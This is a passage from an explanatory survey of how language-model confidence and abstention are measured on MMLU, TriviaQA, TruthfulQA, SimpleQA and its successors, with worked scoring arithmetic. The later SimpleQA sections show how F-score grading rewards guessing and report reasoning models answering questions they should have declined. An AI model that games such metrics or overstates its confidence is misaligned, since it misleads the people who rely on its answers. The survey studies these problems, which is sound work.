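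Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model is given only the question and writes an answer, which a grader model checks against the reference. They tested this on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can verify. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, while multiple-choice grading on the same problems reached only 0.26. Most of the multiple-choice disagreements were false positives, where the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without seeing the options.

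The format also affects comparisons between models, as several changed rank when they had to write their own answers. Answer matching provides a way to judge written answers, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence in them.

### Where MMLU stands now

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated in 2020 that experts would score about 89.8% on MMLU. By March 2023 the pretrained GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, which left later models little room to improve. High accuracy also makes the calibration test easier. A model that reports 100% confidence in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. That would be 0.56 at GPT-3's accuracy and 0.14 at GPT-4's, even though in both cases the model's confidence does nothing to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

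MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, has ten options instead of four, which lowers the score for blind guessing, and the lowest possible confidence, to 10%. Its makers had GPT-4-Turbo write the additional wrong options. This seems to have made the options easier to tell apart, since Chandak's classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options, slightly more than on MMLU. Chandak's group noted in 2025 that developers were still reporting multiple-choice scores for new frontier models, and work by Luo's group shows that MMLU was still used in calibration research in 2026.

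That research used open models, whose output probabilities anyone can read after downloading the weights. The developer of a closed model decides whether users can see its probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave Hendrycks and colleagues the probabilities for GPT-3 in 2020, but it returned only text when Zheng's group tested GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023. Repeating the GPT-4 comparison on another model also requires a version from before post-training, which that model's developer may never release.

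Even when the probabilities of the four letters are available, they are less informative for models that reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written "so the answer is B", it gives B a probability close to 1 as its final answer, however weak its argument was.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes how several groups have started asking models how sure they are, partly because post-training makes output probabilities less well calibrated. In 2023, one of these groups found that the confidence levels post-trained models stated were better calibrated than their output probabilities, though later work found that the stated levels were also too high.

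Testers can also infer a model's confidence from its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted models' MMLU answers in several languages by how much certainty the wording expressed. Of the answers that GPT-4o phrased with strong certainty, 15% were wrong (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). For the Llama-3.1 models, accuracy was about the same whether the wording expressed strong or weak certainty.

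## TriviaQA: confidence when the answer is free text

A question such as "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" gives a model no options to choose from, so the model has to write the answer itself. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 such questions and their answers, collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The set has 40,478 different answers, and a model can write something that is not among them.

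TriviaQA began as a reading test. Each question came with documents from Wikipedia or a web search, and a program had to find the answer in them. The best program in 2017 got about 40% right. A person who used the Wikipedia documents, and abstained when the documents lacked the necessary facts, got 79.7%. Researchers later dropped the documents and had language models answer from memory, a format called closed-book.

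The original test did not record confidence, and programs had to answer every question. Joshi and colleagues mention in a footnote that their data could also be used to teach programs when to abstain, but they left this to future work.

### One fact, many wordings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the main difficulty with the question "What is the capital of France?". Suppose a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The most probable string has a probability of only 0.5, but the model gives the claim that Paris is the capital a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. In general, the probability of a meaning c, given the question x, is the sum over all the strings s that express it:

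p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over every s in c

If a model split its probability this way on 100 questions and its preferred claim was right on 90 of them, its ECE would be 0.40 if confidence were the probability of the string, and zero if it were the probability of the claim.

This sum over wordings has a single term when the options are lettered, but nobody can list every wording of a free-text answer, so a tester can only estimate it. A string's probability also shrinks as the string gets longer, because it is the product of the token probabilities. A common remedy is to take their geometric mean instead, so that ten tokens with 90% each give 90% rather than 35%. This keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long, but the result isn't the probability of any string or claim, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the method has little theoretical justification.

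### From lettered options to "true" or "false"

One way around the problem is to turn the open question back into one with fixed options. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), with four pretrained models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

The experiments started with multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection. When models chose from lettered options, the largest ones were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions they often answered incorrectly. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter.

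A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them with each other. To test whether it could also tell that an option was wrong in its own right, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". This sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt did not correct this. Good calibration on four listed options therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can recognize when all of them are wrong.

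A simpler format worked better. For each exam question, the researchers took the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, showed them to the model one at a time, and asked whether each was (A) True or (B) False. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, except when the probabilities it gave were near 0% or 100%, where it was overconfident.

The same format also works for answers that the model writes itself. The model first answers an open question. The tester then shows it the question again with its answer and asks whether the answer is true. The probability the model gives to "True", written P(True), is its confidence. Because this probability applies to one particular answer, the tester does not need to add up the probabilities of different wordings. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on TriviaQA and four other tasks: arithmetic, Lambada (filling in a missing word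 in a passage), GSM8k (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

Without solved examples, P(True) was higher for right answers than for wrong ones but badly calibrated, with typical values close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

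The models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people. Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of smaller models, perhaps because those models' mistakes were more obvious. Some of the good calibration curves were easy to achieve. The smaller models got nearly every GSM8k and HumanEval problem wrong, so a P(True) close to zero on every answer was enough to make them well calibrated.

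Kadavath and colleagues studied pretrained models almost exclusively. In one short experiment with post-trained versions, the models seemed badly calibrated on questions with lettered options, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. P(True) has done less well in more recent work. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested ten models in six languages and found an average ECE between 0.27 and 0.37 on its three question sets. Accuracy was lowest on TriviaQA, but P(True) separated right from wrong answers best there.

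### Predicting whether the model knows the answer

A model needs a proposed answer to estimate P(True). Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

To make the training data, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label. On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's predicted probability of "I know", called P(IK), was very well calibrated. They then tested the model on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8k.

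| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

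The ability to rank questions carried over from trivia to arithmetic, but the probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.194. On Lambada, they were worse than always giving 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The model scored 0.431 because its P(IK) was far too low on almost every passage.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, it gave 78%, although its training had included no such articles.

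A model might get these results just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, on TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model itself could answer, but the differences of five and seven points are small.

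The name "I know" can also be misleading. If a model picks a number at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, it will be right about three times in four, so its correct P(IK) is about 75% whether or not it knows what a composite number is.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues went back to the "Paris" problem and estimated the sum over wordings by sampling. They used OPT, a family of pretrained models from Meta, and drew ten answers to each of about 8,000 TriviaQA questions. A smaller language model then compared the answers in pairs and grouped two together if each implied the other when read with the question. This model was right 92.7% of the time on 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand.

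They summarized the groups by their entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

SE = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all meanings c

In the example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 if each string counts separately and 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one. If the second string were "Rome", grouping would leave the entropy at 0.94.

This "semantic entropy" was better than entropy over strings at predicting which answers were wrong. With the 30-billion-parameter model, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.83, against 0.80 for string entropy adjusted for length. Even counting distinct meanings reached 0.79, since the model gave 1.9 different answers on average to questions it got right and 3.9 to questions it got wrong. Semantic entropy also did much better than P(True). However, the OPT models were smaller than Kadavath's largest model and saw 10 solved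 examples instead of 20, so this test may have understated how well P(True) can work.

The experiment measured discrimination, not calibration. ECE cannot be computed from entropy, because entropy is not a probability of being right. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC because a Brier score would need the total probability of every way of writing the correct answer. Agreement between samples can also be misleading, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero.

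Later researchers measured calibration over groups of answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* draws 50 answers per question and uses a language model to group them by meaning. Drawing 50 answers allows confidence to vary in steps of 2 percentage points.

### Asking for a percentage

Having the model state its own confidence takes the least compute. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), using five post-trained models and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. In another version, the model gave two guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the more probable one. For comparison, they sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence in it.

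| Model | ECE from ten samples | ECE from one guess with a stated probability | ECE from two guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.049 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.060 |

The stated probabilities were better calibrated for all five models. The paper mentions squared gaps in its definition of ECE, so its values may not be comparable with those from other studies, but the comparison within the table holds. Having the models reason in writing before answering did not help. Asking for phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers worked about as well for GPT-3.5-turbo and somewhat worse for GPT-4.

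The result was less clear for deciding when to abstain. Tian and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of answers a tester keeps. This area is the accuracy of the kept answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. By this measure, stated probabilities from a single guess were worse than sampling for Claude 1 (0.839 against 0.915), Llama (0.793 against 0.865) and, slightly, GPT-4 (0.937 against 0.950). Part of the difference may come from the answers themselves, because the most common of ten answers is often more accurate than a single one.

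Good calibration on trivia did not carry over to other questions either. When GPT-4 stated one probability, its ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA, but 0.201 on SciQ (science exam questions) and 0.350 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). Testing on TriviaQA alone would have suggested that GPT-4's percentages were almost exactly right.

### How the judge changes the result

All these figures depend on how the testers decided whether an answer was right. Joshi and colleagues used exact match, which requires the answer to be the same string as the reference. About 93% of TriviaQA's answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these they also accepted the other names Wikipedia lists for the same subject. For numbers and other phrases, only one form counted. Even with the alternative names, exact match rejects "It's Paris" when the reference is "Paris". Kadavath and colleagues also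 compared strings, and they put ten solved examples in each prompt so that the models would nearly always answer in the expected form.

Kuhn and colleagues used a looser rule based on Rouge-L, a score for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They counted an answer as right if its score against the reference was above 0.3. This accepts "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars", which exact match rejects, but it also accepts "Franklin Roosevelt" for "Theodore Roosevelt", which scores 0.5. In a check of 200 TriviaQA answers, the rule agreed with a human 96% of the time. They then scored the same model under four rules:

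| Rule for a correct answer | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 |
| Rouge-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 |
| Rouge-1 (shared words in any order) above 0.5 | 45.7% | 0.835 |
| Exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 |

Discrimination hardly changed between grading rules, but accuracy varied by 11.2 points. This affects calibration because ECE is always at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If average confidence is 50.6%, ECE can be zero under the loosest rule but must be at least 0.112 under exact match. An average confidence halfway between the two accuracies gives an ECE of at least 0.056 under both rules, so no set of confidences for these answers could be well calibrated under both.

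The difference can be larger still with a grader model, even when the questions have lettered options. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* scored ten models on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, by exact match on the option letter and again with a grader model. Accuracy was 52.3% by exact match and 65.8% with the grader. By exact match, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, but with the grader the gap was only 3.8 points.

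Whether an answer is marked correct can depend on the grader model and its prompt. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade TriviaQA answers because GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed too often with a human. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that even the same model can grade an answer differently when the prompt changes. For some of the disputed TriviaQA questions, the right answer depended on the date.

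A grader's mistakes can also affect the confidence levels a model learns in training. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to state better confidence levels, using GPT-4o to decide which TriviaQA answers are right. The paper acknowledges this risk but argues that averaging over many answers reduces the effect of any single error. Averaging would not correct a grader that is consistently too lenient, though. Researchers still use different rules for deciding which answers are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a sentence-similarity score with a threshold of 0.6 for TriviaQA, rather than string matching or a grader model.

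### Credit for saying nothing

None of these TriviaQA tests gave a model credit for declining to answer. An early set that did was TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?". The largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers tried draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, then wrote 380 more without testing them. Questions chosen this way tend to produce confident mistakes, which probably explains part of GPT-4's high ECE on them.

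Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it made no false statement, so "No comment" and "I don't know" were truthful. As they point out, a model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Its score of 100% would beat the 94% scored by the person they tested.

Human judges therefore also rated whether each answer was informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often it was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative, so much of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from less informative answers.

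The two scores are opposite extremes of the threshold rule. Truthfulness gives an abstention the same credit as a correct answer, so t = 1 and a model risks losing credit by answering unless it is certain. The combined score amounts to binary grading, with t = 0. Neither score rewards a model for answering when it is fairly sure and abstaining when it is not. TruthfulQA also did not require models to state a confidence level, so it could not show whether a model said "I don't know" to the right questions.

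### Why TriviaQA became too easy

By 2023, TriviaQA was no longer difficult for the best models. In Tian's test, GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was about 95%. When a model gets nearly everything right, a calibration test has few wrong answers, and almost none at low confidence. Such a model will also have a low ECE if it reports 100% confidence every time, as on MMLU.

The questions and their answers had been on public trivia websites since before 2017. Joshi and colleagues removed those websites from their documents so that programs could not simply look up the answers. A language model trained on much of the web may have seen the same pages, so it may answer correctly only because it memorized them.

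Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 answers from their best program that had been marked wrong. The key was wrong for three of them and omitted a valid answer for three more. Since the program failed on about 60% of the questions, these faults affected roughly 3.6% of the whole set, which was minor for a program with 40% accuracy. But if a model's true accuracy were 97%, the faults would lower its measured accuracy about as much as its own mistakes, and its justified confidence would look like overconfidence.

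In 2024, OpenAI published SimpleQA, a harder set of questions that leading models often got wrong. The answers leave little room for dispute, and each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which records when a model declined to answer.

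## SimpleQA: short answers graded correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 questions about narrow facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A model answers from memory, in its own words, and can decline to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the set and how eight models did on it.

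### How OpenAI built the set

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write the questions. Each question needed one indisputable answer. A trainer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The answer also had to stay the same over time, have a web page to support it, and be available by the end of 2023.

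The questions also had to be hard. The trainer graded four responses from OpenAI models to each draft question and could keep it only if at least one response was wrong. For most of the project, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from GPT-3.5 instead, which made the new questions slightly easier and the set more useful for testing small models.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or could change, or if all the sources came from one website.

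Wei and colleagues estimated how many faults were left by having a third trainer answer a random sample of 1,000 questions. A grader model rejected 56 of the answers, which they then checked by hand. The grader was mistaken about 15, and in 13 cases the third trainer had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 revealed real problems, such as a question that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. This implies an error rate of about 3%, if the grader accepted no wrong answers. The check would also miss any mistake that all three trainers found repeated online.

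As with TruthfulQA, keeping only questions that models get wrong can distort a calibration test. Suppose a model answers 1,000 draft questions with 90% confidence, gets 900 right, and gives the same answers every time. It is perfectly calibrated on the drafts, but a filter that keeps only its mistakes leaves 100 questions that it always gets wrong with 90% confidence. OpenAI's filter was milder because it required only one wrong response out of four, and the responses came from several model versions. It still makes models look more overconfident, so some of the overconfidence that SimpleQA finds in OpenAI's models may come from the choice of questions. Anthropic's Claude models were not used in the filtering and also scored low, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the set is hard for models in general.

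### What the three grades record

A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and grades the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
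| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge | Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Does not give the whole reference answer and does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Hedging doesn't change the grade: a wrong answer is still incorrect, and a right one still counts as fully correct. A model that writes "possibly Virgil van Dijk, but I'm not sure" when the answer is someone else gets the same grade as one that names van Dijk without any doubt. The grades therefore show whether the model committed to an answer, but not how confident it sounded. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each grade and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300.

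An "incorrect" grade doesn't show why the model was wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination" more narrowly than most, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its prompt. By this definition, a model that repeats a false claim from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. SimpleQA can't distinguish that error from an invented answer.

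### Ranking the models of 2024

The table gives the launch results in percent and two penalty scores calculated from them, in points per 100 questions. The o1 models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
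| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | −13.4 | −308.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | −81.9 | −805.9 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 | −562.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 | −168.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 | −171.3 |

By accuracy, GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9.3 points. But GPT-4o answered almost everything, while Claude declined about a third of the questions and made far fewer errors. Their net scores are

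GPT-4o: 38.2 − 60.8 = −22.6
Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 28.9 − 36.1 = −7.2

so Claude is ahead by 15.4 points. At L = 9, where answering pays only above 90% confidence, the lead grows to 213 points:

GPT-4o: 38.2 − 9 × 60.8 = −509.0
Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 28.9 − 9 × 36.1 = −296.0

The two models tie when 38.2 − 60.8L = 28.9 − 36.1L, which gives L ≈ 0.38 and a threshold of about 27%. GPT-4o is the better choice only for someone who would accept an answer with a 27% chance of being right.

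All eight models have negative net scores, so a program that declined every question would outscore them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this point after re-scoring the launch results at L = 1 and L = 2. GPT-4o ranks second by accuracy but sixth at L = 1, below Claude 3 Haiku. At L = 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku take the first two places, and the order is the same at L = 9.

Those two models may still have been poor at knowing when to abstain. Claude 3 Sonnet attempted a quarter of the questions and got only 23% of those right. When the penalty for wrong answers is high, it beats other models mainly by answering fewer questions. To measure its judgement, a tester would also need to know how often it would have been right on the questions it declined, which the three grades don't show.

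### Why the F-score rewards guessing

Wei and colleagues also combine the grades into an F-score. Let c be the share of all questions that the model gets right and a the share that it attempts, so that c/a is its accuracy on attempted questions. The F-score is the harmonic mean of c and c/a:

F = 2 × c × (c/a) / (c + c/a) = 2c / (1 + a)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, c = 0.289 and a = 0.650, so F = 0.578 / 1.650 = 0.350. GPT-4o has a higher F, at 0.384, and also has higher accuracy.

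The formula also determines when a guess pays. Suppose a test has N questions, and a model has attempted A of them and got C right, so that F = 2C / (N + A). It now considers one more question, on which its chance of being right is q. If it guesses, the number of attempts rises by 1 and the expected number of right answers by q. The expected F-score becomes 2(C + q) / (N + A + 1), which is higher than before when

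(C + q)(N + A) > C(N + A + 1)
q(N + A) > C
q > C / (N + A) = F/2

A guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. This threshold, and with it the effective penalty for an error, is lower for weaker models. It is 19% for GPT-4o, equivalent to an error penalty of only 0.24, and 4% for Claude 3 Haiku, whose F-score is 0.082.

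If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had guessed on the 35% of questions it declined and got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would have risen from 28.9% to 35.9% and its F-score from 0.350 to 0.359. But its incorrect answers would have risen from 36.1% to 64.1%, and its net score would have fallen from −7.2 to −28.2.

Appendix B of the SimpleQA paper, which examines a guess with an even chance of being right, agrees with this rule but doesn't go as far. With C correct, I incorrect and U unanswered questions, apart from the one in doubt, its inequality is

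(2C + 1) / (2C + 2I + U + 2) > 2C / (2C + 2I + U + 1)

The left side is the expected F-score after guessing, and the right side is the F-score after declining. Multiplying out leaves 2I + U + 1 > 0, which is always true. The F/2 rule gives the same result, because F cannot exceed 1 and so the threshold cannot exceed 50%. But the appendix mentions only the 50% figure, which understates the problem. The threshold approaches 50% only for a nearly perfect model, and it was below 23% for every model in the launch table.

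Wei and colleagues suggest avoiding this loophole with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, although someone has to choose the penalty. With their example of L = 9, a model would need at least 90% accuracy on attempted questions to get a positive score. The best model, o1-preview, reached 47%.

### Two calibration tests with different results

The SimpleQA paper tested calibration separately from the grades, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. The models were prompted for a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%, which discouraged them from declining to answer.

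In the first test, Wei and colleagues sorted the answers by stated confidence into 15 equal-width bins and plotted the accuracy of each bin. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it for all four models.

The second test used repeated sampling instead of the stated figures. Each model answered every question 100 times at temperature 1, which leaves its output probabilities unchanged. Wei and colleagues grouped identical strings, took the most common answer, and used its share of the 100 samples as the confidence. They sorted these answers into 30 bins of equal size. Accuracy again rose with confidence, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

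In both tests, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini. The paper shows the results as curves and gives no ECE.

Wei and colleagues don't explain why the two tests gave such different results, but the most likely reason is that they measure confidence differently. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. When a model doesn't know a date, its samples tend to scatter over many dates, so the share of the most common one falls without the model having to judge its own certainty. A stated percentage is more text that the model has to write, and it can write "90%" beside each of those scattered dates.

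The second test's method also makes its plot weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. Matching exact strings counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers, which lowers the measured confidence and can hide overconfidence. Taking the most common answer probably raised accuracy too, as in Tian's test on TriviaQA.

Tian and colleagues had found the opposite, that stated probabilities were better calibrated than agreement between samples. Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference, because a model that states about 90% for nearly everything looks well calibrated only on questions it mostly gets right.

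Neither test shows whether a model declines the questions it is least confident about. Testing this would require matching each "not attempted" grade to the model's confidence in the answer it would otherwise have given.

### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA's questions turned out to be less varied than their number suggests. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of them asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The group, from Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps:

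| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with ambiguous answers or conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Keep the hardest | 1,000 |

The second-to-last step removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, far more than the 3% error rate OpenAI had estimated. The two figures are not directly comparable, because in earlier steps Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Selecting for difficulty in this way tends to concentrate errors in a set, since models are more likely to be marked wrong on a question with a faulty answer key. After the corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0%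 to 58.4%, and the final selection of hard questions lowered it to 55.6%.

Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. The original grading prompt required numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, so an answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was graded incorrect because the reference answer was 8,282. The new reference answer allows anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted instead of incorrect.

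The table gives some of their results in percent. The net scores follow from the other columns.

| Model | Correct | Attempted | Correct when attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.9 | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 53.8 | 52.3 | +7.2 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 99.3 | 52.0 | 51.9 | +3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 97.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 | +2.9 |
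| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 33.9 | 36.9 | 18.7 | −8.9 |

Claude Opus 4 was seventh of the 13 models by F-score, behind GPT-4o, but it would be fourth by net score. When it answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5. By 2025, a few models had finally scored better at L = 1 than a program that always declines, but at L = 9 every model in the table would still be far below zero.

### KoSimpleQA

How often a model declines can also depend on the language of the question. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 938 questions about Korean culture, with rules similar to OpenAI's, and tested open models on it. The best, HCX SEED-14B from the Korean company Naver, got 31.6% right, compared with 2.4% on the English SimpleQA. Among the largest models of each family, Llama 3.1-70B ranked first on SimpleQA but sixth on the Korean set.

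Ko and colleagues then translated their questions into English. HCX SEED-14B declined to answer 6.1% of them in Korean and 44.9% in English, and its accuracy fell from 31.6% to 8.5%. Llama 3.1-70B declined 0.2% in Korean and 40.5% in English, but its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 27.2%. Llama thus answered more often in Korean, where it was less accurate, whereas a penalty for errors would reward declining more often there.

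Ko and colleagues also made the "not attempted" grade stricter. Some responses gave an invented reason for not answering, such as that no clear records exist, and the older prompt often graded these the same as "I don't know". The new prompt counts them as incorrect, along with irrelevant answers and gibberish. On one model's responses, it raised the grader's agreement with human experts from 75% to 98% in distinguishing incorrect answers from those not attempted. A model's abstention rate therefore depends partly on how the grader defines abstention.

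Unlike the original paper, *KoSimpleQA* reports ECE, computed from stated confidence on attempted questions. ECE was 0.615 for HCX SEED-14B and 0.700 for Google's Gemma 3-27B. Adding these to the models' accuracy on attempted questions, 33.6% and 28.3%, gives average confidence of roughly 95% and 98%. The more accurate models had lower ECE, but, as on MMLU, this is little evidence of how well models judge their own answers when they are almost always certain.

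### Reasoning models decline less often, with exceptions

The o1 models declined to answer more questions than the GPT-4o models did. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggested that the o1 models might be using their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer.

Open reasoning models did the opposite. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models of the same size. "Distilled" models learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, and some are then trained further with reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics or code problems. The last column shows how many questions each model declined on SimpleQA and FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time.

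| Model | Accuracy on SimpleQA | ECE on SimpleQA | Questions declined, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant | 6.0% | 0.625 | 1,136 |
| 14B, distilled | 5.7% | 0.719 | 102 |
| 14B, distilled, then RL | 5.3% | 0.705 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, assistant | 5.3% | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| 32B, distilled | 7.3% | 0.702 | 76 |
| 32B, distilled, then RL | 6.8% | 0.624 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, assistant | 21.4% | 0.515 | 480 |
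| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 29.7% | 0.324 | 81 |

Most abstentions disappeared in the smaller reasoning models, with little or no gain in accuracy. On questions that the 14B assistant declined and the distilled model answered, the distilled model was right 2.4% of the time. At L = 1, it would lose about 95 points for every hundred of those answers. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, and its stated confidence had a much lower ECE. But it was right on only 11.4% of the questions that V3 had declined, so it still answered many questions it should have declined.

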